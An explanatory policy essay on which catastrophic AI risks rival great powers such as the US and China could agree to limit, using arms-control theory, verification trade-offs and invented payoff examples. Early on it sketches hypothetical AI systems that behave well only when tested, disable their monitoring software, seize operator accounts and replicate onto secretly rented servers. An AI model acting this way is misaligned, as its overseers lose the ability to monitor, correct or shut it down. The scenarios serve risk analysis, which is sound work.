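# Which Catastrophic AI Risks Could Rival Great Powers Agree to Limit?

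## What does it mean for an AI risk to be separable from great-power rivalry?

An AI risk is separable from great-power rivalry if rival governments can act on it together without giving up something they value in their competition. The United States and China compete over AI because they expect it to bring economic growth and military strength. The technology's dangers are unlikely to make either country stop competing, but some of them threaten both. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that by September 2026, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

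How separable a risk is from great-power rivalry depends on whether governments want the dangerous capability, whether the harm would fall on all of them, what they would have to give up to reduce the risk, and whether each could check the other's compliance without exposing secrets. Loss of control, autonomous replication, biological uplift and cyber offence differ on these points, partly because different people would cause the harm.

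### Four dangers and who would cause them

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside their operators' control, and that control is hard or impossible to regain. Suppose a company lets an AI system manage most of its research computers, but training has left the system with a goal its makers did not intend. The system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well then, but later it switches off the software that monitors it. By the time engineers notice, it controls the accounts they would need to stop it. Someone could also instruct a system to escape, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes unintended loss of control as the more common concern.

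Definitions of loss of control vary in breadth. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which excludes a chatbot that merely misbehaves. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Negotiators who used the European definition would be bargaining over many ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones.

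Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human approval. For example, a firm might give an AI agent a budget and a cloud account to keep a website online. By the time the firm cancels the project, the agent could have copied itself to servers rented under a false name, paying the rent with money it earns online. Staff could shut down only the copies they knew about. No one intended the harm in this case either, although a criminal could release such a system deliberately.

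*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists autonomous replication among the capabilities that researchers can track as precursors of loss of control. The two still need separate treatment, because a system could escape control without leaving its data centre, and a self-copying program could be easy to track down. A rule against replication is also easier to write than one against loss of control, because replication is a specific act that involves moving files and using rented servers.

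Biological uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives someone to make or use a biological weapon. In the typical scenario, a terrorist group (a non-state actor) wants to start an outbreak, but none of its members has laboratory experience and their first attempts fail. An AI model then works out what went wrong, as an experienced virologist might have. The harm is intentional, but a contagious disease could spread well beyond the country the group meant to attack.

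Such a group might well prefer an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues explain that these models are hard to police because users can strip out the safeguards and run the model where no company is watching, and the developer cannot recall it after release. Openness also lets researchers inspect a model, and lets people who could never afford to train one adapt it to their own language or trade. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have become important suppliers of open-weight models, so a rule about releasing them would affect Chinese commercial interests as well as terrorists.

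Cyber offence here means breaking into, spying on or damaging computer systems, with AI doing part or all of the work. Criminals do this too, but deliberate operations by states matter most for rivalry. An intelligence service might use AI agents to search for unknown flaws in the software that runs a rival's power grid, then leave a hidden way in for use in a war. Software can also do physical damage. The Stuxnet worm of 2010 reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts, probably without help from modern AI.

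The risk of an AI system escaping human control overlaps with great-power rivalry in hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends continuously monitoring systems with frontier-level hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, because they could power fully autonomous cyber agents. A government that builds AI to break into foreign networks is therefore also developing skills that an escaped system could use.

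### Unwanted harms and costly remedies

As a first guess, the risks can be ranked by what governments want. No state wants an AI system that it cannot command, or one that spreads across the world's computers on its own, so loss of control and autonomous replication look like the easiest risks to agree on. Biological weapons come close behind. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans them outright, and *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts 190 parties to it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declares consistent support for complete prohibition in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). A few states remain outside the treaty, including Israel, according to the *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States* kept by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Cyber offence comes last, because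 many governments build and use cyber weapons.

There are strong reasons for this guess, since motives are hard to change by negotiation and a government that already dreads an outcome doesn't need to be persuaded that it is bad. But the guess is incomplete, because even when every state wants to avoid a harm, the measure that would prevent it may require some state to give up something it competes for.

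Cholera in the nineteenth century is a good example. It killed people in British and French cities alike, and no government wanted it. The main remedy available was to quarantine ships, which was a heavy burden for a country that depended on shipping. *Adrien Proust* (Torén, Lindgren and Blanc, 2026) describes how Britain argued at an international conference in Paris in 1851 that quarantine was useless against cholera, and how it continued to resist any rule it thought might hinder trade. *Quarantine* (Collingridge, 1897), a lecture by the medical officer of the Port of London, explains that a country's risk of importing disease grew with its trade, so England had unusually strong reasons both to keep infection out and to keep its ports open.

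Agreement came only in 1892, when the French delegate Adrien Proust proposed at a conference in Venice to sort ships into three classes. Clean ships could sail on. Ships that had carried cholera faced quarantine for a period that depended on whether new cases had appeared in the previous seven days. Medical inspection and steam sterilisation were also expected to reduce the need for detention, according to *The past and present of pandemic management*. Britain blocked the text at first and ratified it after a further meeting that year. Better knowledge of how cholera spread surely helped, but the rules had also become less burdensome, since healthy ships no longer had to wait.

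Measures that reduce AI risks can also put a country at a disadvantage. Six more months of testing might reduce the chance of losing control of a new system, but a government that imposed the delay on its own companies would give a rival six months to catch up. Cooperation can create risks of its own. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques also make models more capable, so joint research could strengthen the other side. Joint tests of what a model knows about weapons could leak national secrets, and a partner could plant a hidden flaw in jointly built software.

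Other remedies may require little sacrifice. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could give its rival a technique that reliably stopped AI systems from replicating without approval, provided that the technique revealed nothing sensitive. It is unclear whether anyone can build one. The example still shows that the first guess is only a start, because two dangers that governments fear equally may have remedies that require very different sacrifices, and one country may have to make most of them.

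### From parallel statements to verified limits

A narrow agreement, binding or not, covers one defined danger and leaves the wider rivalry as it is. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up any warheads, and the United States kept its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

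The loosest form is a pair of parallel statements, in which each government declares the same aim and pursues it separately. Bucknall and colleagues call this "coordination" and reserve "collaboration" for joint work. In September 2026, the White House and China's State Council each announced a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), nearly match, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Parallel statements are quick to make because they can leave out the difficult parts. In November 2026, for example, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

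Notification is more demanding, because one government must tell the other about an accident or a planned test before the other can misread it. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting arms. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government in a crisis may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A channel for reporting incidents could help, but only if the government that had the accident is willing to admit it.

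In more demanding forms of cooperation, each side accepts a limit and lets the other verify its compliance. This takes technical work as well as political will. During the Cold War, American and Soviet experts worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements. Rivals can also carefully limit the access they give each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which did not limit weapons, members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before take-off. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty.

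### Why the United States and China are the central pair

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and a limit that bound only one of them would leave the other free to build the system the limit was meant to prevent. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) makes the same point and adds that each country sees the other as the problem. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that no framework can work without both countries, though he rejects the idea of the two running the world's AI rules as a "G2". Russia matters mainly for its record on biological weapons and cyber operations.

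Official contact between the US and China on AI is more recent and more limited than contact between their scientists. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries and write papers on AI safety together. AI was not on the agenda of a US–Chinese presidential summit until 2023, and the two governments held their first official talks devoted to it in Geneva in May 2024.

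Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, began earlier. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 rounds on AI and international security since October 2019. Scholars and retired officers can explore ideas in such meetings without committing their governments. Much of the work is basic. The two institutions have published three reports on AI terminology, which is useful because a phrase like "loss of control" has several meanings even in English. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, writes that experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading. But her centre hosts the talks, and participants are probably more open to cooperation than the officials who would have to approve an agreement.

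### Why negotiators look for physical dangers

Many disputes about AI concern the content it produces, and the two governments disagree about which content is harmful. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". A comparable American rule would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. A treaty against "harmful content" would therefore have to settle whether criticism of a ruling party counts as harm, and each side would suspect the other of using safety as cover for censorship or propaganda. Xiao asks Washington not to view every part of AI governance as ideological competition, which is easier when the subject is a virus or a power station.

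Both governments understand deaths and blackouts in much the same way. The reported agenda for the Beijing summit of May 2026 fits this pattern. The Wire China relayed American media reports, not officially confirmed, that the AI topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. None of these topics requires the two governments to agree about politics. But both armed forces want autonomous weapons, so a danger can be entirely physical and still be hard to separate from the rivalry.

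## What lets rivals limit a dangerous technology?

States rarely agree to limit weapons, even when a limit would benefit them all. If two rivals each build a hundred tanks, neither gains an advantage, but both have paid for the tanks. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this as puzzling as war, since negotiation could produce the same balance of power without the expense. Global military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016.

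Coe and Vaynman consider fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation for why rivals fail to limit dangerous technologies, because a government can dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect it. Opening every base and factory to inspectors would leave little room for doubt. A full explanation must also show why states seldom do this.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets a rival can exploit. An inspector who visits an air base to look for banned missiles also learns the base's layout and how to attack it. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

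They work it out in a model with two states. One could arm, and the other watches it and can respond with weapons of its own or with war. Under a deal, the watching state offers better terms in their other disputes, and in return the first state does not arm. If spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough, the deal needs no inspections. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, such a deal is possible when

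[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. It equals the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period (λ), times the gain from success compared with being punished (G), minus the programme's cost (k). On the left, S is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. A state that cheats loses that reward if its programme succeeds and becomes known, or if its rival detects the programme before then, which happens with probability τ. Detection doesn't have to be certain, but it has to be likely enough that cheating isn't worthwhile.

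Where spying falls short of that, the state has to admit inspectors. They must see enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their own government would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit the weaknesses they found, than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military use, however great the temptation to cheat.

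Between the two world wars, for example, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. French officials remarked that it was hard to lay a ship's keel without the world knowing, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship "from one source or another". The treaties therefore included no inspections, and they held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

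Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made commercial planes could soon make bombers. Inspection could have helped. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France feared German rearmament and wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused because it wanted to hide its military weakness, not forbidden weapons. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they learned how low the stocks were.

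Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq before 2003, where Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces partly because the United States was trying to overthrow him. During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American experts designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

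These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered. But three chosen settings aren't enough to establish how often it was the main obstacle. Treaties can also fail even when observation is easy, as when Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits after their politics changed.

New technology may not ease the trade-off, either. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that better monitoring tools do not always make agreements easier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to AI. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also be used to infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, and a rival could store those records until it had better software. He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected country verify exactly what they collect, but concedes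 that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state.

### Distinguishability and integration

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, a rival has to inspect closely to detect cheating. When integration is high, close inspection also reveals a great deal about the rest of the country's armed forces and economy.

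Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast someone could turn the civilian version into a weapon. They judge integration by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each extra unit. They apply the scheme to 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution. Some of these changed over time, which gives 29 episodes.

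| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Examples | What negotiators face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Few obstacles |
| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear technology | Cheating is hard to spot, but states can tolerate inspectors |
| High | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Inspectors might see too much, but states can manage with few or none |
| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 | Inspectors are both necessary and too dangerous |

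Nuclear technology shows why low integration helps. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing. But they learn little there about the country's tanks or ships, and most governments have accepted inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", because rivals almost never reach agreements there. Space technology moved into this zone. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could identify them. By the 1970s, commercial and military users both depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on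 the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless.

Rockets, by contrast, became easier to limit. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that military missiles had also moved into underground silos, while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped. Neither government had separated its missiles from its space rockets to make arms control easier, which suggests that a state could also make such a separation deliberately.

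### How biological and cyber weapons fit

In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate cyber weapons from 1969 to 2020 as low in distinguishability and high in both military and civilian integration. Companies test their own networks with the tools attackers use. No treaty bans the development of cyber weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe count the case as "strong" support for the dead-zone prediction.

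Vaynman and Volpe divide biotechnology into two periods. From 1915 to 1953, distinguishability, military integration and civilian integration were all low. They expect narrow agreements in such cases, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 was one, since it prohibited the use of biological weapons but allowed states to keep them. They therefore again score the support as strong. From 1953 to 2020, distinguishability and military integration stayed low, but civilian integration was high as genetic engineering spread through medicine and industry. For this period they claim only "moderate" support for the dead-zone prediction.

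The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections is easy to explain, but Vaynman and Volpe would have expected no agreement at all. They suggest that the United States accepted the ban because it saw little military value in the weapons, had already decided to give up its own, and thought the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. Its own lack of interest in the weapons seems to have mattered more than whether it could verify Soviet compliance. The Soviet Union did cheat, and Vaynman and Volpe wonder whether having no treaty might have been better.

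The mixed rating is also not enough to predict whether an industry will admit inspectors. Chemical technology has the same rating as biotechnology, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that chemical companies had relatively few valuable secrets left by then and gave way on inspections, whereas biotechnology companies were guarding new research. This is plausible, but they had to study the negotiations to find it out.

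The list of 24 technologies excludes AI because it covers only complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not technologies such as electricity that improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that verifying limits on the most general models would probably require disclosing algorithms and training data. They propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", whose members would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate hardware.

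That judgement is about AI as a whole, and a rule about one danger might be much easier to check. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) also suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. But a government can then respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a minor intrusion but would be useless against a catastrophe.

### Four tests and one inequality

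Both theories mainly explain why states fail to make deals that would benefit them. Comparing dangers also requires asking how much states would benefit from limiting each one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) distinguish whether a limit is desirable from whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value, which they consider the most important factor, weighed against how horrible the weapon is. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and verify that others do, and how many states must take part.

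This work supports the four tests of whether rivals can limit a risk while still competing: whether they want to use the dangerous capability themselves, whether its harm would reach all of them, how much they would give up by adopting the remedy, and whether they can check each other's compliance.

The tests fit into a simple inequality. A state accepts a limit if

B > V + D + C

B is the expected harm to that state that the limit would avoid. V is the advantage the state gives up, including both the capability and the cost of the remedy. D is the damage from inspection, and C is the expected loss from undetected cheating. Checkability covers both D and C, and a vague rule increases C because the parties can dispute what counts as cheating.

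States can sometimes make a ban easier to verify by broadening it, but at a greater economic cost. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Cheating would have been much easier to spot, and inspections might have been unnecessary, but the economic loss could have been far too high. Their model leaves out such losses, which is one reason to test the cost of the remedy separately.

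Two examples with invented numbers show how the terms work together. Suppose two governments consider requiring every AI developer to run a certain safety test before releasing a model. Each believes the rule would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and each would lose 1,000 units in a disaster, so B is 10. Each would lose 3 units from the delay and, because inspectors would see only the test results, 1 unit from lost secrets. Each sees a 10% chance that the other will cheat undetected and cause it a loss of 20 units, so C is 2.

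Now suppose they consider banning military AI that finds flaws in foreign software. The ban would cut the chance of an equally damaging disaster from 4% to 2%, so B is 20. But each government would give up intelligence worth 15 units, and inspectors inside its cyber units would learn secrets worth 8. The chance of undetected cheating is 40%, and such cheating would cause a loss of 30 units, so C is 12.

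| Invented proposal | B | V | D | C | V + D + C | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety test before release | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Accept |
| Ban on military flaw-finding AI | 20 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 35 | Refuse |
| The same ban with closer inspection | 20 | 15 | 20 | 3 | 38 | Refuse |

The governments refuse the ban even though it would prevent twice as much harm as the safety test. Closer inspection wouldn't change their decision. Cutting the chance of undetected cheating to 10% would lower C to 3, but inspectors would see so much that D would rise to 20. A sensor that detected all cheating and revealed nothing else would reduce C and D to zero and make the ban acceptable, since 20 is more than 15. If the intelligence were worth 25 units, no sensor would be enough. Daley also argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

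An agreement has to leave both governments better off. If one of them leads in AI, the delay for safety testing might set it back 8 units instead of 3. Its losses would then total 11 units against a gain of 10, and it would refuse. The rival would still come out 4 units ahead, so it could offer a trade concession worth 2 units, and both would gain.

Nobody can put reliable numbers on these terms, and officials in two capitals might give estimates of B alone that differ by a factor of ten. The inequality is more useful for identifying which term blocks an agreement, because different terms call for different remedies, such as a better sensor or a trade concession.

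### Relative gains, domestic politics and enforcement

The trade concession in the example works only if each side is content to gain even if the other gains more. Many scholars of international relations think that rivals care more about who gains more, since an advantage for one is a threat to the other. Writing about nuclear weapons, Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government set on superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. This is less convincing for AI, because a government that expects a temporary lead to become permanent may think that no concession is worth as much as winning. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) begins its case against limits with AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which corresponds to a very large V in the inequality.

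Even when two governments would both gain from an agreement, they may hold out for better terms. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains that when officials seem too eager for a deal, the other side is likely to demand more concessions. For instance, the more Americans stress the value of a crisis hotline, the more China can show resolve by leaving it unanswered. He also thinks leaders must fear the lack of an agreement before they will negotiate seriously. During the Cold War, they were not frightened enough until the Cuban missile crisis. B in the inequality is therefore the harm as leaders perceive it, and an accident could change it overnight.

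Domestic politics can block a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than seismologists' estimates, according to Daley, who draws on the historian Nancy Gallagher. American opponents of the ban could point out that an explosion in a large enough cavern might escape detection, and supporters could answer that digging one in secret would be very hard. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) argues that dovish presidents have more trouble than hawks persuading others that an arms reduction is safe.

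Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks have a case only because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. That is probably true of some hawks. But no fixed amount of evidence counts as enough, so an opponent who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always ask for more.

Detected cheating must also have consequences. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls what happens after detection the fundamental question about compliance. Coe and Vaynman assume that the injured state will end the deal and respond as it would have without one. They add that a slow response need not rule out a deal, because the response would have been just as slow without one.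 Their argument holds only if the injured state learns of the cheating at once, which might not happen with AI. Daley points out that a government that discovers a forbidden system after its makers have trained and copied it has had no warning.

Finally, an agreement that solved all these problems at signing may not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. By then, according to BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, the United States, Russia and China had begun to move beyond the technology the treaty's drafters had in mind.

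### Accidents and non-state actors

All of this theory is about weapons that governments choose to build. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state cheats when the gain is worth the risk of punishment, and inspectors look for something it has hidden. An AI accident could happen without any such decision, for example if laboratory staff in a hurry skipped a test without their government knowing. Inspectors would then have to look for a missing precaution, which may be harder to notice than an extra missile. The threat of punishment would also do less good, because carelessness is not a deliberate choice. But a government has its own reasons to prevent an accident at home, and might welcome a rival's warning.

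The theory applies even less well to terrorists and criminals, because they do not sign the agreement. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger from very advanced AI is that it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. A government could keep every promise about its own forces and still fail to stop them. Its rival would need to know whether that government was able and willing to police its own companies and citizens, and spy satellites would be little help in finding out.

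Export controls are a closer comparison. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree to restrict sales of nuclear technology, and Vaynman and Volpe observe that members of such a group violate the agreement by selling the technology, not by acquiring it. Members give up sales and the chance to arm friendly countries, so V is mostly commercial and diplomatic. C also changes its meaning, because the loss comes from a supplier ignoring a restricted sale, and the country that suffers may be neither the buyer nor the seller.

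## Does every state want to avoid losing control of AI, and would it pay to?

The first guess was that loss of control would be among the easiest risks to agree on. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, accepts that great powers want to exploit AI for their own advantage but argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe. That is probably true, but it is less clear how much advantage a government would give up to make a catastrophe less likely.

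### The case for a common interest

A large enough accident would cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that people could misuse a powerful model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Trade would also spread the damage. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who expect that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing would have global effects. An AI system that escaped human control could cause similar damage even if nobody intended an attack.

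Rival states have the strongest shared interest in preventing the worst accidents, which have never happened. They have less shared interest in preventing smaller ones. China might benefit, for example, if an escaped AI system damaged only American companies.

Some Americans with security backgrounds think the interest is strong enough to build on. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and companies. Kelly had worked on cybersecurity at the White House and Beall on AI strategy at the Pentagon. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured talks, and they call making common cause on the risk a strategic choice instead of a concession. But they had gone to make that argument, and people who seek out such meetings are probably more receptive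 than officials who stay away.

The main difficulty is that governments want the abilities that make loss of control dangerous, even if they don't want to lose control. A system that can work for days without supervision, find flaws in software and do AI research is valuable, but those abilities would also make it hard to stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, asks for international safety standards and also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

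### What Beijing and Washington say

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is the most useful official document on the Chinese side. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, released it in September 2025 after consulting leading laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. The appendix says that people should keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers should consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

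Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a commentary on the regulator's website. According to China Daily (2025), he wrote that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

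The framework isn't binding, and loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in it. China's binding AI rules have mostly been about politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer expect that priority to last. They also judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk, both in speeches and in practice. Still, they think the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it better evidence of real concern than a text written for foreign diplomats. It may also lead to technical standards. Four months after the first version, the same standards body drafted a plan for standards to carry it out, and ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

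The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, mentions cooperation under multilateral mechanisms. But Sheehan and Singer do not think the framework lays the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

Beijing also has reason to worry about the survival of Communist Party rule. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue system that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's hold on power. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders feel they can manage their own laboratories and worry more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing would want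 to know what Washington is doing about American companies, and could ask even if it distrusted American motives.

Concern for regime security could also make an agreement harder. A ruling party that fears for its own control will want AI systems that obey it, and may count a model that spreads forbidden political ideas as out of control. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, notes that the Chinese use many definitions of "loss of control". American negotiators could accept a definition based on whether operators can shut a system down, but hardly one based on its loyalty to the party. The same fear would make Beijing reluctant to let foreigners inspect the systems it relies on to govern.

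American officials have sent mixed signals. Kelly and colleagues cite a newspaper profile of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. The Center for American Progress reports that by September 2026 the government had also used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and had persuaded OpenAI to release one of its models gradually. Washington will therefore sometimes delay American companies, but when reporters and officials began to discuss a broader slowdown, Bessent rejected it on September 8: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

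Bessent's objection was about what China would do, and he did not deny the danger. A government can believe in the danger and still refuse to slow down.

### Why shared fear may not produce restraint

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two states compete for a prize worth 100, such as the economic and military benefits of building the most advanced AI first. Each can be cautious or race. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races alone wins 90% of the time. Each state that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each state would lose L.

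Suppose L is 300, so a disaster is three times as bad as the prize is good. If both states are cautious, each expects half the prize, or 50. If one races alone, the chance of disaster is 10%, which lowers each state's expected payoff by 30. The racer then expects 90 − 30 = 60, and the cautious state expects 10 − 30 = −20. If both race, the chance of disaster is 20%, and each expects 50 − 60 = −10.

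| | State B is cautious | State B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State A is cautious | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −20, B gets 60 |
| State A races | A gets 60, B gets −20 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B is cautious, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by being cautious. If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −20 by being cautious. So both race and get −10, when both would have got 50 by being cautious. This happens even though both understand the danger and agree completely about how bad a disaster would be.

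The result changes if L is larger. Racing raises a state's expected share of the prize by 40, from 50 to 90 if its rival is cautious and from 10 to 50 if its rival races, but it also lowers the state's payoff by a tenth of L. Racing is therefore the better choice if L is below 400. Above 400, caution is better whatever the rival does, so neither state would need a treaty. At L = 500, for example, a state that races alone gets 40, but would get 50 by being cautious.

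Beliefs about the probability of disaster matter just as much. With L at 300, racing is no longer worthwhile once each racer adds more than about 13 percentage points to that probability. A government that estimates 10 points will race, while one that estimates 15 will hold back. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of a future AI system that precisely, so two well-informed governments could easily make opposite decisions.

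If two governments disagreed about L, the less worried one would benefit. Suppose one believes L is 300 and the other believes it is 500. The first races, the second holds back, and the second wins only 10% of the time. Each government therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger when talking to its rival, take it less seriously at home, and distrust the rival's warnings.

Some Chinese commentators distrust America's motives for seeking AI talks. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American request to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster CCTV asked for any talks to begin by separating genuine security threats from "what is merely technological competition". It also demanded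 that the United States first show that its rules bind its own companies. These suspicions are easy to understand, because the United States already uses export controls on chips to try to slow China's AI and could use a safety treaty for the same purpose.

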